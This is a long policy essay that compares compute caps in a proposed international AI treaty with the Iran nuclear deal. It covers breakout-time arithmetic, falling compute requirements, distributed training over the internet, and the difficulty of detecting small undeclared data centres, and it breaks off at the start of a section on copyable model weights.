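| Years after signing | Compute needed for the unwanted model (FLOP) | H100s needed to train it in 90 days | Compute that would have matched a run at the cap when the treaty was signed (FLOP) |
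|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

The chip numbers assume 40% utilisation. The cap prevents the unwanted model from being trained for two years, though only barely by the end. After three years, anyone with 1,200 H100s could train it within the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a similar calculation, in which a run that takes 10,000 H100s needs only about 1,000 two years later.

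If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the margin is gone after one year. Across Ho's interval, the margin could last anywhere from seven months to three years and four months, and the negotiators would not know how long to expect.

The 2015 Iran deal did not have this problem, because Iran's permitted centrifuges could do no more separative work in the tenth year than in the first, and making a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium would still take about 5,400 SWU.

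### H100-equivalents and SWU a year

A cap on hardware can be set in SWU per year for centrifuges and in H100-equivalents for chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the chips sold so far, converts a chip by dividing its peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The peak for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it uses specifications on paper.

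Centrifuge ratings aren't exact either, and those for Iran's oldest type range from 0.8 to 1. But separative work is all a centrifuge does, so one number covers it. Chips do several kinds of work, and one that is twice as good as another for training may be four times as good for inference. To produce each token, a chip has to read weights from memory and often exchange results with other chips, and either step can slow it more than the arithmetic does. The index in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) therefore rates chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. In Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold by this index, while 8-bit computing power, which H100-equivalents measure, grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent therefore had nearly 1.8 times as much capacity for running agents as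 a year earlier, and a cap set in H100-equivalents would not have accounted for that increase.

A chip's rated performance also depends on the number format. The think tank IFP notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are substantially more powerful than the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, when rated on 4-bit operations. A treaty could name the format or multiply operations by their length in bits. According to Epoch AI, the choice makes little difference in most cases, because speed usually doubles when the length of the numbers halves. But a legal limit gives chipmakers a reason to design chips that break this pattern. Nvidia has already built the H20 specifically to stay within American export thresholds.

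None of these refinements would account for better algorithms. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents is still rated at 10,000 even if better algorithms let it train a model that used to require 100,000.

### Can the limits keep up?

The simplest response to a falling compute requirement is to lower the threshold, which Barnett accepts governments would have to do. To keep the tenfold margin in the example, they would have to cut the cap to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP within three years. About 120 H100s could do that much training in 90 days. A cap that low would apply to many more companies and universities, most of which have no interest in dangerous models. Hidden clusters would also be smaller, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect detection to be the first part of enforcement to fail as clusters shrink. Writing a schedule of cuts into the treaty would spare the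 parties a negotiation every year, but they would have to guess the rate in advance, and if they guessed too low, the treaty would stop working even if everyone complied.

Governments could instead restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Barnett thinks some such restrictions would probably be needed to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the leading models, so a secret programme that hired the best of them might attract notice. The Iran deal also limited research on advanced centrifuges, but those limits mattered much less, because a better centrifuge would have shortened Iran's breakout time without changing the separative work needed for a bomb. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, and they can spread as a short description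 or a few lines of code.

Interviews with researchers would also achieve little if AI systems did the research. Tadepalli modelled a world with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers. In 49% of his simulations, better software alone kept AI progress accelerating. He warns that this share is not a probability, and his model leaves out bottlenecks in the compute for training and experiments, which a training cap would tighten. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a limit on chips alone.

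The uranium measure is not completely fixed either, since skilled weapon designers need less uranium per bomb. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg of enriched uranium, more than twice the IAEA's significant quantity. But physics limits the savings. A chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape, and a smaller piece of uranium loses a larger share of them through its surface. Designers can compress the metal or surround it with a material that reflects neutrons back, but each helps only up to a point. A design that needed a quarter of the IAEA's amount would still take more than 1,300 SWU, and a further fourfold saving would be far harder to achieve.

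At a threefold reduction each year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of four about every fifteen months. Training presumably also has a minimum requirement, but nobody knows what it is. Barnett considers the possibility that a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, and expects that controls on compute would be infeasible by then.

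## Is there an AI counterpart to a bomb's worth of uranium and to breakout time?

According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), the American negotiators of the Iran deal started with a target of one year's breakout time, then chose caps on centrifuges, enrichment level and stockpile to meet it. Different caps could have met the same target, such as a larger stockpile with fewer centrifuges. To design an AI treaty this way, negotiators would need to know how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model, how much of that work existing models already contain, and how fast the permitted chips could do the rest.

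### How the Iran deal's caps add up to a year

One significant quantity, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%, takes about 5,360 SWU to make from natural uranium.

The deal also let Iran keep about 203 kg of uranium at 3.67%, which gave it a head start. Enriching all of that to 90% yields 7.6 kg and takes only about 530 SWU. The remaining 20.2 kg has to come from natural uranium and takes about 3,890 SWU, so the total is about 4,400. The time then follows from a division:

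breakout time = SWU still to do / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

If each of the 5,060 permitted centrifuges does 0.9 SWU a year, together they do about 4,550, and Iran would need between 11 and 12 months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Without the permitted stock of enriched uranium, it would need 14 months. When Iran first broke the stock limit, in July 2019, IAEA inspectors measured 205.0 kg of uranium, and the limit was 202.8 kg. By the same arithmetic, the extra 2.2 kg shortened the time needed by less than a day.

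The inputs to this estimate are uncertain. The Washington Institute, a think tank, puts the output of each of Iran's oldest centrifuges at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, which gives a breakout time of 10 to 14 months. An operator in a hurry could also use more uranium to reduce the enrichment work needed. With tails at 0.4% instead of 0.3%, the breakout time would fall from 11–12 months to a little over 10.

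Analysts also differ on how much uranium a bomb needs. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* assumes a core of 16 kg, the amount in a design Iraq tried to perfect in the 1980s, and calculates that enriching it would take about 4,000 SWU. Its estimate of breakout time is also one year, because it leaves out the permitted stock and rates each centrifuge at 0.79 SWU a year. With enough low-enriched uranium on hand for a bomb, the estimate drops to 2.9 months. The report also cites experts who think a moderately skilled team could build a bomb with 7 kg.

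The significant quantity is itself a convention. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) objects to the common description of it as the minimum for a bomb. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg and the IAEA uses 8 kg. Adopting the lower figure would require IAEA inspectors to visit about twice as often, and Moore considers the agency chronically short of money. The number is therefore partly political. But the figures for uranium differ by at most a factor of about four, and experts can use the physics of a chain reaction to debate them.

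The biggest assumption is that Iran adds no centrifuges during the year. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critique from a Philadelphia think tank, pointed out that analysts could not find even a hypothetical way to disable surplus centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo. *Coming Up Short*, a newsletter analysis of later options, estimates that even if a deal left Iran with no working centrifuges and no enriched uranium, breakout would take perhaps six to seven months, assuming Iran had advanced centrifuges on hand.

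Breakout time is still useful, but "one year" was a planning figure that could be off by months even for a bomb of the assumed size.

### The same arithmetic with chips

For chips, the calculation is

time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The draft *International Agreement* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and let groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside monitored facilities. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them perform 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP a second and would take about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach the limit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would take about three days at the same utilisation.

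| Number of H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The draft itself gives two years for the 16 chips, because it assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. The disagreement is like the one over whether a centrifuge does 0.75 or 1 SWU a year, but somewhat larger.

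The arithmetic carries over to AI, but the breakout times it gives are a problem because they are so short. Iran's breakout time was a year because it had few centrifuges, and that year was supposed to leave room for diplomacy. AI companies already run clusters that could pass 10^24 FLOP within days, and they can switch from serving customers to training almost at once. In response to this objection, the *International Agreement* says that decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them might stretch the time needed to a decade or more, but it prefers to let people keep using today's models and to rely on monitoring the chips. Warning would then come almost entirely from inspectors noticing a forbidden training run, rather than from slow hardware. The draft still provides for limits on annual chip production, so that no party can build up a large reserve and then leave the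 agreement.

For a state that has no suitable data centre, construction takes longer than training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses this to work out how much notice a member should give before leaving a treaty that caps training compute. It considers a country outside the treaty that has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and has begun to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest current plan for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. The paper therefore recommends four months' notice, so that members could still stay ahead. This is perhaps the closest AI equivalent to a breakout time based on physical constraints, but it measures the time needed to match a legal limit, and it is shorter if a smaller data centre is enough.

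### A limit without a finish line

In the treaty, 10^24 FLOP is closer to the Iran deal's 300 kg cap on uranium hexafluoride than to a significant quantity, the 25 kg of uranium-235 that a bomb was supposed to need. The Iran deal's negotiators could check their cap against that 25 kg, but the drafters of an AI treaty have no such figure to check 10^24 FLOP against.

The *International Agreement* says that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and that its numbers are guesses. It sets the limit slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, on the expectation that models below that level would be safe with the algorithms of the time. Past experience is a sensible basis for a cautious limit, but it can't show how far above the limit the danger begins.

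In the table, an owner of 10,000 H100s is three days from a dangerous model if 10^24 FLOP is enough and ten months away if it takes 10^26, a hundredfold difference. Disagreement about the size of a bomb core matters less. A core of 7 kg instead of a full significant quantity would cut Iran's breakout time about ninefold, to five or six weeks, because the permitted stock alone would yield just enough uranium. The compute needed for a given AI capability also falls several-fold a year, so the column that applies changes over time.

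*AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests a treaty that defines a dangerous model by what it can do. A model would count as dangerous if it could improve itself with full autonomy or help someone carry out a biological attack. The treaty would permit only models that a well-funded team would need two to three years to turn into a dangerous one. As in the Iran deal, the limits trade off against each other, so a treaty could permit a stronger model if it also cut the number of chips that one owner may hold.

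The proposal sets a target of two to three years to allow for an expected error in the estimate. A pause designed to give three years might give only one, which would still leave governments time to react, while a pause designed to give one year might give four months. This margin is reasonable, but setting it still requires an estimate. Iran's breakout time can be estimated from a count of machines, the weight of the uranium stock and a formula, whereas the estimate for AI requires a forecast of research progress, on which forecasters disagree by years.

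*AI Breakout Time* also argues that AI differs from uranium because AI progress speeds up towards the end, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does nothing to speed up the second half. That is true of the amount of uranium but not of the enrichment level, since the step from 60% to 90% is very quick. The real difference is that engineers can calculate this speed-up in advance, while nobody has a formula for the speed-up in AI, which comes from models helping with the research.

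### Is a bomb all or nothing, and AI a matter of degree?

A critic can go further and say that AI has no equivalent of a first bomb. In their AI Frontiers commentary, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the strategic value of a first nuclear weapon is binary, because even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states must treat its owner. They point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 as a sign of how much getting a first bomb matters. They group AI with aircraft carriers, engines and electricity, whose value depends on quality and quantity. If they are right, there is no particular event for an AI breakout time to count down to.

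Even in the nuclear case, one bomb's worth of uranium is an imperfect threshold. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) says that a single bomb of an untested design has limited security value and is not an effective deterrent, so Iran would be unlikely to accept the consequences of a breakout for just one. FPRI distinguishes nominal breakout (enough material for one bomb) from effective breakout (enough to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon). Testing uses up the first bomb, and the test may fail, as North Korea's early tests did. FPRI regards even three bombs' worth as a gamble for Iran, and producing that much with the permitted centrifuges and uranium stock would take about 3.3 years.

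Uranium also has strategic value before it becomes a bomb. The Arms Control Association describes how Iran, after the United States left the deal, broke the deal's limits in small, announced and reversible steps to gain leverage over sanctions. Its breakout time shrank from about a year to between three and six months by June 2020, while the State Department still assessed that it was not working on a weapon. Iran had no bomb when it was struck in 2025, so the strikes show how seriously other states take a country's approach to a bomb, rather than that everything changes once it has one.

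Even so, there is a step, and although it may extend over the first few bombs, it's narrow enough for governments to plan around. It also requires a known kind of material. Horowitz and Kahn's contrast therefore still holds, but less strongly.

They allow an exception for AI. A breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give whoever made it a lasting lead, and then AI would have a binary effect too. They set this aside because the concept is ambiguous and unproven, and because advanced AI is already valuable before that point, which makes acquiring it unlike acquiring a bomb. The second reason is weak, given how much Iran got out of uranium that was not yet weapons-grade. The main disagreement is over the first. The *International Agreement* rests its entire case for a treaty on this exception. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully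 carry out the destruction of humanity, and it holds that this must not happen even once.

Another gap in the argument from continuous value is that a model's strategic value to its owner is different from its danger to everyone else. A model's skill at biology may rise smoothly from one version to the next, but at some point a small gain makes it good enough to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and that gain has a very large effect. Horowitz and Kahn say that such risks deserve to be taken seriously but may turn out to be hypothetical, and that other things, such as training more physicists, also make weapons easier to get. These points bear on how large the risk is, but they don't show that it grows gradually.

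The builders of the first atomic bombs could estimate beforehand how much uranium they needed. Even if AI has a sharp threshold, there is no theory for calculating how much compute it takes for a model to become superintelligent or able to help an amateur make a virus, and developers may find out only by testing the finished model.

### A rival's level as the finish line

If the value of AI is a matter of degree, governments fear falling behind, and the threshold can be the other side's level of development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this case. Two countries agree to pause development when the follower is six months behind the leader. The response window is the time the leader would have to act before the follower caught up, if the follower secretly resumed development.

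At the start of the pause, this takes 12 months rather than six, because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In the model, compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year, so a secret programme started two years into the pause would need only 5.74 months. A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and by month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one country. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8.

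The Iran deal was meant to keep breakout time at a year for a decade by freezing the number of centrifuges. Gan's window shrinks because the pause stops research but lets hardware keep growing, which is a good argument for capping chips as well. The estimates in months deserve little weight because they come from an illustrative scenario, and the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader, 81% at the start, is a model output that no one has measured. Knowing when the follower would catch up is also of limited use to a government worried about superintelligence, because two countries can be level while both are close to building something dangerous.

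### An existing model as stored work

Breakout time depends as much on the starting material as on the end product, because enrichment work already done doesn't have to be repeated. The next table shows how long Iran's 5,060 permitted centrifuges would need to produce one significant quantity from different starting stocks, again assuming 0.9 SWU a year per centrifuge and tails at 0.3%.

| Starting stock | SWU still to do | Breakout time |
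|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,360 | 14 months |
| 203 kg at 3.67% (the permitted stock), the rest natural | 4,400 | 11–12 months |
| 740 kg at 3.67% | 1,920 | 5 months |
| 126 kg at 20% | 510 | 6 weeks |
| 42 kg at 60% | 126 | 10 days |

A trained model stores past work in much the same sense, so whoever holds the weights can begin post-training at once. The *International Agreement* therefore sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The paper considers it feasible to prevent large modifications to those models, but not to prevent people from using them.

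The lower limit, 10^23 FLOP for post-training, fits badly with the rule on small clusters. Sixteen H100s need five years for a new run of 10^24 FLOP but only six months for 10^23, or about 73 days on the draft's own assumptions. The slowness of small clusters therefore protects the limit on new runs quite well but does little to protect the limit on post-training. Enforcing the post-training limit would depend on informants, intelligence work and the ban on research into new methods.

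By the formula, uranium at 3.67% has already had 64% of the enrichment work done, and uranium at 60% has had 98%. How far along an existing model is depends on how much post-training a dangerous capability takes. Suppose the original run used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes 10,000 chips about 90 days. If the post-training needs half as much compute as that run, a third of the total is still to come, and the weights are roughly comparable to reactor fuel at 3.67%. The same chips would take another 45 days. If it needs a fiftieth as much, the weights are roughly comparable to uranium at 60%, and the chips would finish in under two days.

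The evidence doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. The estimates in the Epoch AI essay, in which single techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, favour the second. But they come mostly from ordinary tests, such as mathematics and science questions, and good results on those are weak evidence of what it would take to add a dangerous skill that a model lacks. Developers also publish hardly any figures for post-training compute. Some models may be too small, or have learned too little in their first run, for any amount of post-training to make them dangerous. By contrast, enriching uranium to 3.67% is always progress towards weapons grade, because every path from natural uranium passes through that level. A developer who wants a much larger model often starts again from random weights, and then the compute spent on the old model doesn't count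 towards the new total.

In another respect, a model is worth more than its stored compute. A good model can write training code and suggest experiments for its successor, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help run a centrifuge. *AI Breakout Time* treats this as very important and proposes that governments destroy the weights of at least the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models of September 2026, to move everyone's starting point back.

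A breakout estimate starts from the size of the uranium stockpile, which inspectors can weigh only while they have access. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported in November 2025 that the IAEA had gone five months without checking Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. An estimate for AI would similarly have to include models that companies use only internally. Destroying weights would move the starting point back only as far as the best open-weight model, since people all over the world hold copies of it. *AI Breakout Time* puts open-weight models just six to eight months behind the leading models.

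## Must AI chips be connected in one place, as centrifuges are?

Centrifuges in a cascade have to stand close together because uranium flows continuously between them through pipes. Without the pipes, workers would have to collect each stage's output in containers and carry it to the next, a few grams at a time.

An operator can split enrichment into a few stages at separate sites. Iran enriched uranium to a few per cent at Natanz, then raised some of it to 20% at Fordow, more than 100 km away. But each plant needed complete cascades, and the uranium travelled between them in cylinders that an inspector can weigh.

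AI chips exchange only data, which can travel over any cable. How far apart they can be depends on how much data they must exchange and how often.

### Why training runs have used fast networks

Training runs are usually divided up by data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the text. After each batch, every group has a list of adjustments, one for each weight. The groups average their lists and all apply the result before starting the next batch, which keeps their copies identical. So one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

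For a model with a trillion weights, one list of adjustments takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per adjustment. Sending it between two data centres over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 takes about 235,000 batches. At 27 minutes per batch, just sending the adjustments would take almost 12 years. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way over a typical home connection would take 5,000 years.

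This is much less of a problem inside a data centre, because each chip commonly has its own link of several hundred gigabits per second and thousands of chips send data at once.

### Exchanging updates less often

The groups don't have to exchange adjustments after every batch. DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication training), a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, works in rounds. All sites start a round with the same weights, and each trains on its own text for a fixed number of batches without contacting the others. Each site then calculates how much its weights have changed since the start of the round. The sites average these changes and apply the result to the weights they started from, which gives them the shared weights for the next round. The update also includes some momentum from earlier rounds, which gives much better models than plain averaging.

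With 500 batches per round, average traffic falls 500-fold. In the example, the 27-minute transfer happens 470 times instead of 235,000, so the transfers take just under nine days in total. A 10-gigabit link is then enough.

The chips still have to wait at the end of each round while the 2 terabytes are sent all at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in fragments at staggered times while the chips keep training. Developers can also shrink the updates by rounding each number to 8 or 4 bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round.

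When sites communicate less, their copies of the model drift apart during a round, and averaging them loses some of what each site has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) says the savings in communication "come at the cost of aggregation quality". According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one, though nobody has tested this at anything like 10,000 sites.

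*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the problems this poses for governance, presents the method more favourably. It emphasises that DiLoCo has beaten ordinary training in certain settings and works better as models get larger. Both papers cite the same experiments, and they can both be right because one concerns the number of sites and the other the size of the model.

Google has since removed the need for the sites to wait for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026), a central program merges updates from whichever sites have sent them. The paper reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the bandwidth required fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set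 of benchmarks, against 64.4% with conventional training.

Google's main motive for training across loosely connected groups of chips is reliability. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a conventional system that can drop its broken parts spent only 40% of its time on useful work, while a system of sixteen loosely connected groups spent 86%. Large companies therefore have a commercial reason to perfect this kind of training, whether or not a treaty gives anyone a reason to scatter chips.

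### The largest runs so far

The biggest distributed runs will probably be those of large companies that link several of their own data centres with dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run on 10 gigawatts of chips at several sites. It would use 4 trillion weights for each token and train on 2,000 trillion tokens of text, which takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Such sites draw hundreds of megawatts or more, so splitting the run between them doesn't make it harder to find.

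Smaller groups have been training models over the ordinary internet, using chips from many owners. The table lists three of their runs, with compute estimated at six FLOP per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Loss from distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s, in groups of 8 | 18% of the time spent waiting for updates |
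| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 participants, usually with 8 B200s each | 5.5% of the time spent waiting for updates |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s in five US data centres | about 65% of the speed of chips in one place |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what was then the largest run of this kind. Anyone with the hardware could join or leave, and at least 70 participants did so during the run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over links no faster than good home broadband. Compression made each update more than 146 times smaller.

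The 5.5% covers only time spent waiting. It is harder to tell whether the model also learned less than it would have in a data centre, because nobody trained the same model both ways. The nearest comparison is K2, an open model with 65 billion weights trained in a conventional cluster on slightly more text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam and K2 scored 65.5%, but K2 did better on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues grant that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison loose. It still rules out a very large loss from training across 20 sites.

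Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but its training run was much smaller. Its developers stopped it after two days to save money, when it had used less than a six-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Each participant in Covenant-72B has to hold the entire model, so each needed eight expensive chips to join. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a model cut into 16 consecutive slices, each on a single chip. Every chip sends its results to the next slice and gets corrections back. This is the closest thing in AI to a centrifuge cascade, and it ran between data centres over the internet.

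Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs, and if both rates continued, internet runs would catch up after five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because it thinks the techniques would probably work at frontier scale but the volunteers won't find enough chips this decade. Folding@home, which simulates proteins and is the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak.

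The gap between internet training runs and the frontier is reassuring for a government that wants to regulate only the most powerful models, but it hardly matters under a treaty with a low cap. Covenant-72B has already used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP that the draft *International Agreement* would allow, and Folding@home's peak computing power would have been enough for twenty times that limit.

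### Which chips belong to a cluster?

The edge of a cluster is harder to find than the end of a centrifuge cascade, which an inspector can locate by following the pipes. Sastry and colleagues loosely define a cluster as any compute that works as a single system, which would make the scattered chips that trained INTELLECT-1 one cluster. Under a rule that counts only chips sharing a fast local network, they would be 14 separate groups of eight H100s, each covered by the *International Agreement*'s exemption for groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Yet according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and together the 14 groups did six times that much. Covenant-72B's participants would have been just over the exemption's limit, since eight B200s count as about 18 H100-equivalents.

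Twenty exempt groups of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, while a single group would need five years. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, the resulting model would be about as good as one trained in a single place with a bit over half the compute. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in three months would take 2,000 groups, and the model would only match one trained in a single place with less than a quarter of the compute. The exemption for small groups is therefore a real weakness if a treaty's cap is low, but a fairly minor one if the cap is high.

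Drafters could apply the rule to the training run, wherever its chips are. This closes the gap in the rule's wording, but an inspector who visits one site still can't tell from the hardware whether it is part of a larger run. Counting chips regardless of how they are connected is more practical. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many data centres act as one. They think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites, since 5,000 chips, for example, could contribute to a large run.

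The draft *International Agreement* comes close to this, and exempt groups could use only the chips it left outside declared facilities. The number of those chips would depend on how well governments had tracked the chips sold before the treaty.

### Finding undeclared data centres

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for AI agreements and divided enforcement into three jobs. Inspectors must keep monitored chips from being used to break the rules, governments must keep new chips from going anywhere unmonitored, and someone must find undeclared chips. For each job, they looked for an enforcement breaking point, the compute threshold at which a policy stops being effective.

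The first two jobs remain fairly manageable as thresholds fall. Inspectors check each monitored chip individually and, as a last resort, can have the building's power cut. Only a handful of companies can make advanced chips, so governments can track each chip from the factory or, in the worst case, halt production. Searching for undeclared chips gets harder, because a smaller site gives off weaker signs and could be any of a larger number of ordinary buildings.

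A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and the cooling equipment needed to remove that much heat looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, nothing on the outside is distinctive. The next table compares how visible each site is with how long it would need for a training run, at 40% utilisation.

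| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Can satellites pick it out? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Yes | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Not reliably | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 10 months | 80 years |

A site small enough for satellites to miss would need years to exceed a treaty cap of 10^26 FLOP on training, but could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Satellite monitoring is therefore already inadequate for the strictest proposal, and it will become inadequate for the looser ones as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Distributed training makes this happen sooner, because detection then depends on the size of each site rather than the size of the whole run.

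The 10-megawatt threshold is uncertain because it comes from a single open study, in which a program sorted satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, and that the figures assume an owner who isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is trying to hide it, they would not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger would be difficult to keep secret.

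Electricity records have the same problem. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. A utility could investigate every customer in the first group, but data centres in the second are mixed in with millions of mid-sized commercial customers that use about as much power.

In principle, sales records can be used to track chips at any scale. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips in existence, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Some of the others belong to known smaller firms, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that on the order of a million are unaccounted for. If that is right, the largest hidden cluster could have at most roughly a million chips, which is far more than the 32,000 H100s that can do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But if governments tracked all new chips,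 the number of missing chips could not grow after the treaty began, so the search for them would have to succeed only once, at the start.

### Finding undeclared centrifuges

By these standards, a centrifuge plant is inconspicuous because it uses so little power. Modern centrifuges use 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association, so enriching one significant quantity a year takes an average of about 31 kilowatts. Older centrifuges use more, but even ten times as much power would be only 0.3 megawatts. Running about 30 H100s would also take 31 kilowatts, and they would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

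Electricity and cooling are therefore poor clues to a small enrichment plant, and governments have relied on other evidence. Exiles exposed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence services exposed the one at Fordow in 2009. An AI treaty could also use informants and intelligence services, but its inspectors would have no equivalent of the uranium particles that enrichment scatters.

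Sometimes inspectors know that a plant exists but can't find it. Iran declared the new Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant (IFEP) to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning and the visit never took place. In November 2026, seventeen months later, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted a confidential report in which the agency admits that it "does not know IFEP's exact location". The agency also doesn't know whether the plant contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets of the bombing, though a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location remained unknown.

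Inspectors have been unable to locate the plant at Isfahan mostly because they lack access. Iran has not let them back into any of the bombed sites, and a single visit might have settled the matter. National intelligence services may also know more than the IAEA does. Still, the case shows that inspectors can't always locate a nuclear plant as soon as they hear of it.

A data centre that can train a frontier model is far easier to find than a plant that can enrich enough uranium for a bomb. But the data centre can get smaller, while the plant can't get much smaller because a bomb takes a fixed amount of separative work and modern centrifuges already need very little power to do it. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents may already be harder to identify from outside than the plant, partly because it gives off no particles to sample.

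## What changes because model weights can be copied and are not used up?

A hidden plant or data centre matters because of what it produces. The Iran deal limited this output directly by capping the stock of enriched uranium, as well as the number of centrifuges. Model weights are the closest thing in AI to that stock, since they store the results of training, but capping them would achieve very little. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost, and running the model leaves the file unchanged.

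### Why a cap on a uranium stockpile works

A stock of enriched uranium is finite, it is in one place at a time, and making a bomb uses it up.

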